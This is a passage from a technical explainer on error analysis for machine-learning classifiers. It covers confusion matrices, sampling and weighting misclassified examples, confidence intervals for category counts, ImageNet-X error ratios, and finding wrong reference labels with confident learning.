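# Error analysis of trained classifiers: sorting misclassified examples and finding their causes

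## What error analysis is and what it tries to explain

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or an email "spam" or "not spam". A trained classifier learns to do this from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Each example has a reference label, the class recorded as correct in the dataset, usually by a human annotator. An example counts as an error when the classifier's prediction differs from the reference label, even if the classifier is right and the label is wrong. Error analysis means examining these errors, sorting them into groups and trying to find what caused each group.

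Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. The classifier learns from the training set. Developers keep the development set out of training and use it to compare versions, read errors and choose changes. They use the held-out set, often called the test set, for a final check and do not look at its examples. The separation matters because a developer who has read a hundred errors tends to make changes that suit those hundred. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026), a guide to extracting information from medical records, advises running the system on the held-out set only once, after the developers have fixed every setting.

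The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of examples, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. A confusion matrix breaks these counts down by class. The one below shows invented results for 1,000 development images, where "great cat" means lions, panthers and similar animals. Each row is a reference class and each column is a predicted class, though some authors swap the two.

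| Reference label | Predicted house cat | Predicted dog | Predicted great cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House cat | 370 | 20 | 10 | 400 |
| Dog | 25 | 370 | 5 | 400 |
| Great cat | 35 | 5 | 160 | 200 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal and add up to 900, so the accuracy is 90% and the error rate 10%. The classifier gets 20% of great cats wrong but only 7.5% of house cats and 7.5% of dogs. Its most common mistake, made 35 times, is labeling a great cat as a house cat. A developer now knows which mistake to investigate, but not which 35 great cats were mislabeled this way or what they have in common.

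### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a second classifier also reaches 90% accuracy on the same 1,000 images. Each classifier makes 100 errors, but they could misclassify the same 100 images or have no errors in common. Even identical confusion matrices would not distinguish these cases, because each cell records only the number of images in it.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed error consistency, which measures how much two classifiers agree, beyond chance, in which examples they get right and wrong. If the classifiers have accuracies p and q and their errors are independent, they should be both right or both wrong on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the examples. For two classifiers with 90% accuracy on 1,000 images, this expected share is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, with about 10 images that both get wrong. Error consistency is the observed share minus the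 expected share, divided by one minus the expected share. If the two classifiers have 50 errors in common, they are both right on 850 images and both wrong on 50, so the observed share is 0.90 and error consistency is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. It is slightly below zero if they have no errors in common, and 1 if they have all 100 in common.

Real classifiers with similar overall accuracy can differ considerably in which examples they misclassify. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) compares four digit recognisers on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each recogniser got between 42 and 63 images wrong, but only eight images were misclassified by all four. Classifiers with similar overall accuracy can also differ greatly on a single class. *Describing Differences in Image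 Sets with Natural Language* (2023) compares two image classifiers with accuracies of 75% and 72% on ImageNet, a large benchmark with 1,000 object classes. On pictures of pot pies, one was right 98% of the time and the other 66%.

The difference need not come from the model's design. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of several networks on medical images. The copies of each network differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all the copies had statistically indistinguishable accuracies, yet they disagreed on 1.2% of the images in one blood-cell experiment and 50% in one breast-ultrasound experiment. Every copy gave the same wrong answer for some other images.

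However, there is also evidence that different models make similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues found generally high error consistency among the image networks they tested, reaching 0.79 for two networks of quite different design. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a slightly different measure, which was how often two language models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, the average was about 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models picked the same wrong option more often.

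So a list of errors probably mixes some that many classifiers would make with some specific to this classifier, or even to this training run. Shared errors may come from unclear images, but they may also come from the training data or the reference labels. The networks in the 2020 comparison had all learned from ImageNet, and a gap in common training data would produce shared errors even on clear images. A wrong reference label would also produce them.

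### The error, its category, its cause and its remedy

Ng's handbook for practitioners, *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), defines error analysis as examining the development examples that an algorithm misclassified to understand the underlying causes. Patterson and colleagues also define its purpose as finding the cause. Both definitions include this aim, but looking at examples may not be enough to achieve it.

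One of Ng's examples shows this gap. A reviewer records the errors of a cat-picture detector in a spreadsheet with columns for "dog", "great cat" and "blurry". One row is for a photo of a lion, taken at a zoo on a rainy day, and the reviewer ticks both "great cat" and "blurry".

The error consists of this photograph, the prediction "house cat" and the reference label "great cat". "Blurry" is an error category, a named group into which the reviewer sorts the photograph. Anyone can check whether the category fits by looking at the photograph, without running the classifier.

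A cause of an error is a factor whose removal, with everything else unchanged, would make the error disappear or become less likely. Suppose a classifier labels a blurry photograph of a lion in a zoo as a house cat. Saying that the blur caused the error does more than describe the image, because it predicts how the classifier would treat a photograph that nobody has taken: a sharp one of the same lion in the same pose and the same rain. The predicted improvement may well be false. The training set might have held so few lions that the classifier would take a sharp one for a house cat too, or nearly all its lions might have stood in dry grass, in which case the zoo's concrete floor might be the cause.

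The remedy is whatever the team changes in response. It could add blurred copies of its training images, collect more images of lions, or have the app ask the user for another picture. Asking for another picture might work well enough without making the classifier better at recognizing blurred lions. A team can know the cause of an error but find every remedy too expensive.

Reviewers easily mistake a category of errors for their cause, partly because they see only the failures. If 60 of 100 misclassified photographs are blurry, a reviewer may blame blur, but perhaps 60% of the correctly classified photographs are blurry too. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) warns that people may take a feature common to successes and failures for the root cause. Comparing the errors with the whole dataset prevents this mistake, but it shows only an association. *ImageNet-X* (2022) reports that for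 one image model with 84% accuracy, unusual texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes of a class were each about twice as common among the misclassified images as among all images. Images with partly hidden objects may also be more crowded or worse lit, and the ratio alone cannot show which of these factors caused the errors.

A reviewer's sense of what makes an image hard is also a poor guide to why a classifier got it wrong. The reviewer may blame blur, for example, when something else caused the error. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found an error consistency of 0.33 between pairs of people, but only 0.07 between people and a standard network of the time. Newer models come closer. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for the models it covers, but Xu, Dickens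 and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that no model they tested approached the level of agreement between people.

A sensible category can fit a group of errors without explaining all of them, as Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues showed in *Errudite* (2019). They studied a program that answers questions by picking out a stretch of text. When asked who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*, it picked John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. An obvious category for this error is "distracted by another item of the right type", in this case a name, and 192 errors fitted it. Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen item in each text with a meaningless symbol and ran the program again. In 91 cases, fewer than half, it now gave the correct answer. In 45 it chose the same place in the text, even though only the symbol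 was there, so the error had another cause. In the remaining 56 it chose a different wrong answer, nearly always another item of the right type, which suggests that distraction still played a part.

### The candidate causes

Most explanations that reviewers propose fall under one of six headings.

- The reference label is wrong, as when an annotator overlooks a cat in the background and the classifier finds it.
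- The class definition is unclear: if nobody has decided whether a drawing of a cat counts as a cat, annotator and classifier may each follow a defensible rule.
- The input lacks the information needed, as with some handwritten digits in MNIST that, according to Keysers, could be a 4 or a 9 for all that the image reveals.
- The model is unsuitable, for instance too small to learn the distinction.
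- The training data are too few or unrepresentative, as when Ng's cat app learns from website pictures and then meets the darker, blurrier pictures that people take with their phones.
- The classifier relies on a spurious correlation, a feature that accompanies a class in the data without defining it, such as the dry grass around the lions.

It is hard to tell by inspection whether a model is too small, and the answer varies with the task. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network with a larger one of the same family, average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1% on one kind of tissue scan but stayed at about 83% on X-rays. A separate question is whether an error is irreducible, meaning that no model could avoid it with the information given.

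Finding a spurious correlation in the data does not show that the classifier uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, distinguishes between the correlation and the classifier's reliance on it. It counts an attribute as correlated with a class if the probability of the class given the attribute differs from the overall probability of the class. A trained model may rely on only some of these attributes, so reliance needs separate evidence. A lion's mane would also meet this definition, although it is a legitimate reason to predict "lion". Deciding whether a correlation is spurious therefore requires a judgement about what the class means, in addition to counts from the data.

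The six headings can also overlap. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) starts from the observation that difficult or ambiguous examples are more likely to be labeled wrongly. Blur can therefore cause an error by misleading the annotator. Suppose an annotator mistakes a blurred house cat for a small panther, and the classifier correctly predicts "house cat". The example is counted as an error, and a reviewer files it under "blurry". Blur did help cause the error, but the right remedy is to correct the label rather than train on blurred images.

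Some errors may have no cause that a reviewer could find in the example. Patterson and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which share a cause and so can be corrected with a single fix, from random ones, such as those involving novel misspellings or very rare contexts, which have no common cause. Errors on the medical images on which identical networks disagreed are another kind. The random start of training determined whether a network classified these images correctly, and a reviewer cannot find that cause by looking at the image.

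### Where the practice comes from and what it is for

The confusion matrix predates machine learning as a profession. It began in studies of how people mishear sounds, and Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, was among the early researchers who used it to compare human and machine classification. In character recognition, researchers could print all of a system's mistakes on one page, and doing so raised questions about which ones any system could have avoided. Researchers in language processing developed their own routine of sorting a small sample of errors by hand. Wu and colleagues looked at ten papers that did this and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total.

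As accuracy on image benchmarks rose, more exhaustive reviews of the errors became feasible. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of two leading models on an ImageNet test in which an image may have several correct labels. When a large, accurate model made a prediction that no other model had made, the prediction was a correct label missing from the reference almost half the time. Since then, language models have taken over part of the reviewing. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a judge model identifies the first major mistake in each failed answer and gives it a short label. The procedure then merges the labels into a hierarchy of categories.

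Developers mostly use the results to decide what to work on next. Ng advises examining 100 errors for two hours before spending a month on a fix that might correct very few of them. Error analysis also helps to find faults in a dataset and to choose classifiers worth combining. For example, Keysers calculated that a vote among the four digit recognisers would lower the error rate to 0.35%, from 0.42% for the best single one. In medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences, a team may just need to know which errors remain so that it can judge whether the system is fit for use. A good description of the errors can be enough for that judgement, but removing them requires knowing or guessing their cause.

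## Choosing which errors to examine and reading the counts

A classifier that gets 20% of 5,000 development images wrong has made 1,000 errors. At a minute per image, a reviewer would need almost 17 hours to look at them all, and Ng has rarely seen anyone examine more than 1,000 errors by hand. Most teams therefore examine only some of their errors, and how they choose them determines what they can infer about the rest.

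### Ways of choosing the errors

In a random sample, every error is equally likely to be chosen, so a category's share of the sample estimates its share of all errors. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen errors are blurry images, about 30% of all the errors probably are too. However, the reviewer will spend most of their time on common categories and may never see a rare one.

A reviewer who reads every error will see the rare ones. This is practical for a small set, such as the 1,000 images in the confusion matrix above, which produced 100 errors. The counts are then exact for those images but only estimates for the images the classifier will process in use, because the development set is a sample.

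A reviewer can also read only the errors in the confusion matrix cells that contain the most errors. The largest error cell above held 35 great cats that the classifier mistook for house cats. Reading those 35 is the quickest way to learn what they have in common, but it reveals nothing about the other 65 errors. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) describes choosing errors this way for a survey in which people analysed a bird classifier's mistakes. The researchers grouped the errors by reference label and prediction, took the three largest groups and drew three errors at random from each. These nine errors illustrate the most common confusions well enough, but they can't be used to estimate how common any cause is.

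The cell with the most errors may also not be the most important. A developer quoted in *Challenge AI Mind* (2018) considered labeling a negative sentence positive a serious error, but thought users would forgive a "neutral" label on an ambiguous positive sentence.

A reviewer can make an estimate for all errors by reading a few from every cell, or group of cells, and weighting each group by its number of errors. Suppose 12 of 20 great cats from the fullest cell are blurry, as are 6 of 20 errors from the remaining cells. Pooling the two samples gives 18 of 40, or 45%. But the fullest cell holds only 35 of the 100 errors, so the better estimate is 60% of 35 plus 30% of 65, which is 40.5 errors, or 40.5%.

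Finally, a reviewer can start with the most confident errors. Most classifiers give each class a score, and developers often treat the highest score as the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Errors with very high scores are a good place to look for wrong reference labels and for features that strongly mislead the classifier. However, this selection leaves out close calls, in which the correct class scored almost as high as the predicted one. If 30 of the 100 most confident errors have wrong reference labels, the share among all errors is probably lower, and weighting cannot correct the estimate because the reviewer has read none of the less confident errors.

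Starting with the worst cases seems to be common. Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *VibE*, interviewed seven computer vision engineers and report that they rank the worst results by some metric or group them. One engineer looked at the burger photographs on which a food detector had scored worst. All of these photographs showed other dishes in the background, including bread and side dishes, and it was unclear whether the fries, the bread, both or neither had caused the low scores. The engineer could not have settled this from the worst photographs alone, and also needed to know what was in the background when the detector did well.

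### Ng's spreadsheet and the ceiling

Ng's procedure begins with about 100 misclassified development examples. In the handbook's example, a cat detector sometimes mistakes dogs for cats, and a team member wants to spend a month adding software that handles dogs better. The reviewer counts the dogs among the 100 errors. If five are dogs, even perfect software would remove only 5% of the errors, lowering a 10% error rate to 9.5%. If 50 are dogs, the rate could fall to 5%. Ng calls a category's share of the errors a ceiling because it is the most that fixing that category could remove.

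The spreadsheet described earlier has one column per idea, so a reviewer can assess several ideas in one reading. The reviewer can also change the categories along the way. For example, a reviewer who notices many pictures with Instagram filters can add a column for them and recheck the earlier images. Ng finds categories most useful when the team has some idea how to fix the errors in them, but does not limit the spreadsheet to those categories.

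In Ng's example, the classifier starts with a 10% error rate. These are the totals for each category and the lowest error rate that fixing it completely could achieve.

| Category | Share of errors | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8% | 9.2% |
| Great cat | 43% | 5.7% |
| Blurry | 61% | 3.9% |

The shares add up to 112% because some images have several ticks, so the team cannot add the ceilings together.

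Working on blur could remove the most errors, but it may not be the best project. If the team expects to correct half of the great-cat errors but only a quarter of the blurry ones, working on great cats would remove about 21% of all errors and working on blur about 15%. The choice also depends on how much work each project needs, and Ng offers no formula for making it. The calculation assumes that a fix affects only its own category, but a change to the training data may also correct other errors or cause new ones.

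### How far to trust a count

Another random sample of 100 errors would probably not contain exactly eight dogs. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with a count. For an observed share p in a sample of n errors, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 8 dogs in 100 errors, the interval is about 4% to 15%. For the 43 great cats it is 34% to 53%, so the team can be confident that great cats account for more of the errors than dogs. Two categories with 8 and 12 ticks would be too close to rank with confidence.

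The ceiling is as uncertain as the count. Five dogs in 100 errors are compatible with a true share between 2% and 11%, so fixing every dog error might lower the error rate from 10% to anywhere between 9.8% and 8.9%. The uncertainty hardly affects the decision here, because even a drop to 8.9% is a small improvement for a month's work.

A sample can also miss a category altogether. If a category makes up 3% of errors, a random sample of 100 errors has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of including none from that category. Smaller samples miss such categories much more often.

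| Errors read | 95% interval if 8% of them are dogs | Chance of missing a category with 3% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% to 25% | 47% |
| 50 | 3% to 19% | 22% |
| 100 | 4% to 15% | 5% |
| 200 | 5% to 13% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 6% to 11% | almost zero |

Ng's rules of thumb fit these figures fairly well. About 20 errors give a rough sense of the major sources of error, 50 a good sense and 100 a very good one. Because these rules cover only major sources, a team looking for a rare but dangerous kind of mistake would need a larger sample or a targeted search. A count of zero in 100 is still consistent with a category that makes up as much as 3.7% of errors.

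The intervals account only for the chance variation in random sampling. They do not account for the reviewer's mistakes in judging which images are blurry, and they do not apply to a sample that the reviewer chose by the classifier's confidence or by browsing.

### Keeping part of the development set unread

Developers tend to fit their changes to the errors they have read, so Ng suggests randomly splitting a large development set into a small "Eyeball" set that people inspect and a larger "Blackbox" set that they don't. In Ng's example of 5,000 images with a 20% error rate, the Eyeball set has 500 images, about 100 of them misclassified. The team uses the other 4,500 to compare versions and adjust settings automatically.

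If results improve much faster on the inspected part, the team has fitted its changes too closely to those images and should replace them, either with images from the uninspected part or with newly labeled ones. A small gap between the two parts is not a warning, because chance alone can produce one. If the true error rate is 20% on both parts, the gap will be at most about 3.7 percentage points in 95% of random splits.

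The team still needs the held-out set as well as the uninspected part. The team repeatedly uses the uninspected part to choose between versions, so the classifier can gradually fit those images too, even though nobody looks at them.

The more accurate the classifier, the more images the team must set aside to inspect. With an error rate of 5%, it needs about 2,000 images to obtain 100 errors. If there are too few labeled images to make two useful parts, one to inspect and one to leave unseen, Ng would rather inspect them all and accept a greater risk of overfitting. Reading errors helps less on tasks that people do badly, because a reviewer can seldom tell why the classifier got an example wrong, so the team may do without an inspected part.

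In Ng's scheme, the 500 images are a random sample of the whole development set, so they include about 400 that the classifier classified correctly, which are useful for interpreting the errors.

### Comparing errors with correct predictions

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and 61 of those 100 are blurry. Whether blur matters depends on how common it is among all 1,000 images.

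| Blurry share of all images | Error rate on blurry images | Error rate on the rest | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 1.02 |
| 20% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 3.05 |

If 61% of the errors are on blurry images and 60% of all images are blurry, the classifier does about equally well with and without blur. If only 20% of all images are blurry, it is wrong about six times as often on blurry images as on the others. The error ratio is the error rate among examples with some property divided by the overall error rate. It also equals the property's share of the errors divided by its share of all examples, so the ratio in the second row can be computed as either 30.5%/10% or 61%/20%.

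The ceiling for blur is 61% in both rows, but in the second row it is a much better guide to how many errors a fix would remove. Suppose a fix made the classifier as accurate on blurry images as on sharp ones. In the first row, the 600 blurry images would produce 58.5 errors, 2.5 fewer than before. In the second, the 200 blurry images would produce about 10 errors, 51 fewer than before. These estimates assume that blurry and sharp images do not differ in any other way that affects the classifier's accuracy, which is often untrue.

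The reviewer can make the comparison without tagging all 1,000 images. A random sample of 100 correctly classified images would contain about 60 blurry ones in the first case and 15 in the second. Ideally, the reviewer should tag errors and correct predictions together without knowing which are which, because knowing that the classifier got an image wrong makes it tempting to see blur in it.

A category with a high error ratio may still be a low priority if the property is rare. A property with an error ratio of 5 that occurs in 1% of images accounts for only 5% of the errors. *Error analysis example*, a set of notes on a machine-learning course, describes a similar case in speech recognition. Clean speech and background voices were better choices than car noise once the team considered how much of the data each kind of recording made up. Car noise had looked like the obvious problem when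 the team compared the system's accuracy with people's.

Wu and colleagues applied the comparison to the "distracted by another item of the right type" errors described earlier. These made up 5.7% of the question-answering program's errors, and four of the ten people in a user study had independently suspected distraction. But the program found the exact answer 79% of the time when the text contained a possible distractor, against 80% for all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item. Distractors therefore made hardly any difference to accuracy on such questions, yet removing the wrongly chosen one had corrected nearly half of the distraction errors. Both findings can hold because distraction can cause some errors even if the program usually answers correctly when a distractor is present. An error ratio near 1 is a good reason to doubt that a property explains many errors, but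 the property may still have caused any individual error.

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, turned the comparison into a formal test. They read common errors made by several question-answering systems and proposed features that might make a question hard. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from those features which test questions would be hard, and accepted or rejected each proposal based on how well the predictions worked. A feature equally common in easy and hard questions would not help the classifier tell them apart.

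Such checks appear to be uncommon in everyday work. The engineers in the *VibE* interviews seldom tested their explanations and often went straight to changing the model, the data or the metric. Yuan and colleagues built a tool that compares a group of images with the whole dataset and gives a 95% interval for each average. For designers of language model tests, a checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) includes investigating whether failures correlate with something other than the ability the test should measure.

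### ImageNet-X

*ImageNet-X*, first released in 2022, made this comparison on a large scale. Annotators tagged all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, and 12,000 training images, for 16 factors such as pose, background, lighting and texture. An annotator saw each image beside three typical images of the same class and ticked every factor on which it differed. The typical images were those that a standard network, ResNet-50, had classified correctly with the most confidence. A tick for "pose" means only that the pose differs from that in the three typical images, which was true of 39,862 validation images, or 80%.

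A factor this common cannot have an error ratio above 1.25, even if it appears in every error. The analysis therefore kept one main factor per image, choosing the ticked factor whose name was closest in meaning to the annotator's written description. Pose was the main factor for 15,031 images and texture for 283.

The study divided 2,200 models into four broad groups by whether they had learned from ImageNet labels, from more data, without labels, or with techniques meant to make them more robust. All four groups had similar error ratios. Texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes stood out, as they did for the single model mentioned earlier, while unusual poses and patterns were less common among the errors than among all images. The factors associated with errors varied with the kind of object. For one model, partly hidden objects were a particular problem in pictures of boats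 and snakes, whereas errors on dogs were more often associated with breed and with other objects in the picture.

Some of these ratios depend on very few images. Only 80 images had an object blocking the view as their main factor. If a model with a 16% error rate gets 27 of them wrong, the error ratio is about 2.1, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 2.8. Dividing the images further by kind of object makes the ratios much less reliable. For one network's errors on birds, *ImageNet-X* lists a ratio of 12.9 for both blocked objects and unusual shapes, and 0.0 for four other factors. Such extreme values probably come from very few images. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) used only the ten factors with enough images, which excluded blocked objects.

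Only one annotator tagged each image. The original ImageNet labels are also less accurate for the factors on which models do badly, so some apparent model errors may be label errors.

*ImageNet-X* also includes a controlled experiment on data augmentation, which alters training images so that a model learns from more varied examples. The researchers trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, changing only the strength of one alteration and the random seed. Stronger random cropping lowered the error ratio for unusual poses and partial views but raised it for unusual subtypes. Random color changes lowered the ratio for color and dark lighting, and blurring lowered it for texture and subtypes, but both raised it for pose.

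The increases that the study describes as harmful side effects may be partly due to arithmetic. When each image has one main factor, the error ratios, weighted by how common the factors are, must average 1, so if one ratio falls, another has to rise. Suppose unusual color is the main factor in 500 images and pose in another 500, with 60 and 40 errors. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. If augmentation reduces the errors to 30 and 36, the ratio for pose rises to 1.09 even though the model now makes fewer errors on those images. Readers would need the error rates to tell whether augmentation did any harm.

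The same caution applies to comparisons between models. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found lower error ratios for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, than for models trained on ImageNet labels, but CLIP's overall accuracy was 18 percentage points lower. A ratio of 1.5 with an overall error rate of 33% means an error rate of about 50% on images with the factor, whereas a ratio of 2 with an overall rate of 15% means only 30%. Texture had the highest ratio for every model compared, so the main finding of 2022 held for CLIP too.

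*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) instead compared each model's accuracy on a factor with the accuracy expected from its overall result. By this measure, CLIP models were more robust than other ImageNet models on six of ten factors, including texture, but less robust on pose and partial views. The similarity *ImageNet-X* found across models therefore does not fully extend to models that learn from captions.

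More recent work also looks for differences inside the model. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied two models that answer questions about images. They trained a small additional program to detect whether a model's internal signals contained the evidence for the right answer, such as an object's color. They estimated that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Tags on the photographs could not separate these errors from ones where the model failed to register the evidence, because both kinds can occur on photographs with the same tags.

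## Deciding whether the model, the label or the class definition is at fault

Sorting errors by blur, pose or breed assumes that the classifier made a mistake, but the label may be wrong, or the class definition may be too vague to determine the correct label. A team should check this first because the remedies differ. Adding training images won't fix a wrong label, and correcting labels one by one is no use until someone has decided what the class includes.

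The check matters more as a classifier improves. In one of Ng's examples, wrong labels cause errors on 0.6% of the development images.

| Total error rate | Errors from wrong labels | Errors from everything else | Wrong labels' share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 6% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 30% |

Suppose the label is at fault on 0.6% of images. If the classifier's error rate is 10%, the team can probably leave the labels alone. If it is 2%, almost a third of the errors are label errors, and these may affect which version of the classifier looks best. The gap between two versions with error rates of 1.9% and 2.1%, for example, is much smaller than 0.6%.

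By 2011, part-of-speech taggers, which mark each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, gave about 97.3% of words the reference tag but got every word right in only 56% of sentences. That is roughly what one would expect for 21-word sentences, since 0.973^21 is about 0.56. The remaining errors suggested that better learning methods and input features had little more to offer, and that improving the grammatical categories and the annotated training text was more promising.

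Some words don't fit neatly into a single part of speech. In "a fun party", "fun" has properties of both a noun and an adjective. A convention can make annotators choose the same tag every time, but if a tagger outputs the other one, its analysis of the word isn't necessarily wrong.

### What people made of ImageNet's errors

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked people to judge the errors of image classifiers. Raters saw each image with the model's prediction, the reference label and example pictures of the classes. They could call the prediction a clear mistake, not a mistake, or undecidable, for example if they could not tell two similar breeds apart. More accurate models made fewer clear mistakes, but raters judged a substantial fraction of the supposedly wrong predictions correct and could not decide about others.

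The way ImageNet's creators collected the labels explains many of these cases. They searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked annotators whether the class was present, without showing them the alternatives. An annotator might therefore agree that a picture shows a quill, but would have chosen "feather boa" if offered it. Other labels are incomplete. A picture of a desk with a monitor, keyboard and mouse has only one label, so a model that names another of these objects is marked wrong. In a few cases the class definitions are at fault. Raters cannot tell "sunglass" from "sunglasses" or "laptop" from "notebook", but ImageNet has a separate class for each.

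Beyer and colleagues then made new labels for the 50,000 validation images. Six models suggested labels, and five raters judged each suggestion for the 24,889 images on which at least one model disagreed with the original label. An image could receive several labels, and the researchers discarded the 3,163 images that received none. For the remaining images, the original label was among the new ones 90.0% of the time, and the predictions of the two best single models were among them about 90.5% of the time. By this measure, the predictions of the best models of 2020 were at least as accurate as the original labels.

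A model can also match the reference label by learning the annotators' habits. Most pictures labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so more than one label can be correct. A model that picked one of the acceptable labels at random would match ImageNet's choice about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. They had apparently learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. Some of their matches are therefore weak evidence of how well they recognize objects.

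### How confident learning finds suspect labels

Having five people check every label is expensive, so it helps to have a classifier pick out the suspect ones first. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to do this with any classifier that scores each class between 0 and 1.

Each image's scores must come from a classifier that did not train on that image, because a classifier that did may have memorized a wrong label. One way to do this is to split the data into four parts, train on three, score the fourth, and repeat until every image has a score. The table shows invented scores for ten images.

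| Image | Label | Fox score | Dog score | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fox | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fox |
| 2 | Fox | 0.85 | 0.15 | Fox |
| 3 | Fox | 0.80 | 0.20 | Fox |
| 4 | Fox | 0.35 | 0.65 | Neither |
| 5 | Fox | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dog |
| 6 | Dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | Dog |
| 7 | Dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dog |
| 8 | Dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | Dog |
| 9 | Dog | 0.25 | 0.75 | Neither |
| 10 | Dog | 0.45 | 0.55 | Neither |

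The next step is to set each class's threshold to its average score among the images with that label. The five images labeled "fox" have an average fox score of 0.60, and the five labeled "dog" have an average dog score of 0.80. An image counts as a fox if its fox score is at least 0.60 and as a dog if its dog score is at least 0.80. If an image reaches more than one threshold, it counts as the class with the highest score.

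The method flags only image 5 as belonging to a different class from its label. A simpler method that flagged every disagreement between label and prediction would also have flagged image 4, whose dog score of 0.65 is higher than its fox score. But this classifier usually gives dogs much higher dog scores than that, so the evidence against image 4's label is weak.

The method then estimates how many labels are wrong. Of the five images labeled "fox", three count as foxes, one as a dog and one as neither. Scaling the four counted images up to five gives 3.75 foxes and 1.25 dogs. No image labeled "dog" counts as a fox, so the estimate is 1.25 wrong labels in ten, or 12.5%. Finally, the method ranks the images from lowest to highest by the score for their own label minus the highest score for any other class. Image 5 comes first with −0.80 and image 4 second with −0.30. Because the estimate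 is about one wrong label, a person would check image 5.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Another is that errors in the scores don't move any of them across a threshold. If a dog labeled "fox" should have a dog score of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, the method misses the wrong label when the classifier gives a dog score below 0.8.

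Blurry pictures may break both conditions, since they can mislead the annotator, as in the earlier example, and also make the classifier's scores less accurate. The method can also flag a correct label if the classifier is confidently wrong. High confidence in a class other than the label means that either the label or the prediction is seriously wrong, but it doesn't identify which.

### Checking ten test sets

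In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. Five online workers reviewed each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets, and chose between the original label, the classifier's suggestion, both and neither. The researchers counted a label error if fewer than three workers chose the original label. On average, this check confirmed 51% of the flagged examples as errors, and at least 3.3% of all labels in the ten datasets were wrong.

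| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed | Suggested label better | Both apply | Neither applies | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 10 | – | 3 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 173 | – | – | 552 |

Replacing every flagged label with the classifier's suggestion would have introduced many errors. On ImageNet, workers preferred the suggestion for only 26% of the flagged images. Some of the correctly labeled images that confident learning flagged showed unusual views, such as a close-up of part of an old sewing machine or a runway seen from inside an airplane.

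Confident learning also missed many faulty labels. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them flagged, and spent 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found fault with 41% of the labels on flagged images and 16% of those on unflagged images. Because 89% of all the images were unflagged, this raised the estimated share of faulty labels in ImageNet from 6% to about 20%.

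The results imply that this 20% includes about 6% of all images where another single label was clearly better, about 9% where both labels applied, and about 4% where neither did. A wrong label needs correcting, but an image that fits two classes needs a second label or a rule for choosing between them. Counting all of these as "label error" would hide how often the problem is the rule that each image gets only one label.

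### Auditing the class definitions

Researchers increasingly ask language models to label documents according to a codebook, a written set of definitions and rules for each class. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the model, the reference labels or the codebook caused the errors.

Precision, recall and F1 measure performance on each class separately. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that match the reference label, and recall is the share of that class's examples that the model classifies correctly. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one figure, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

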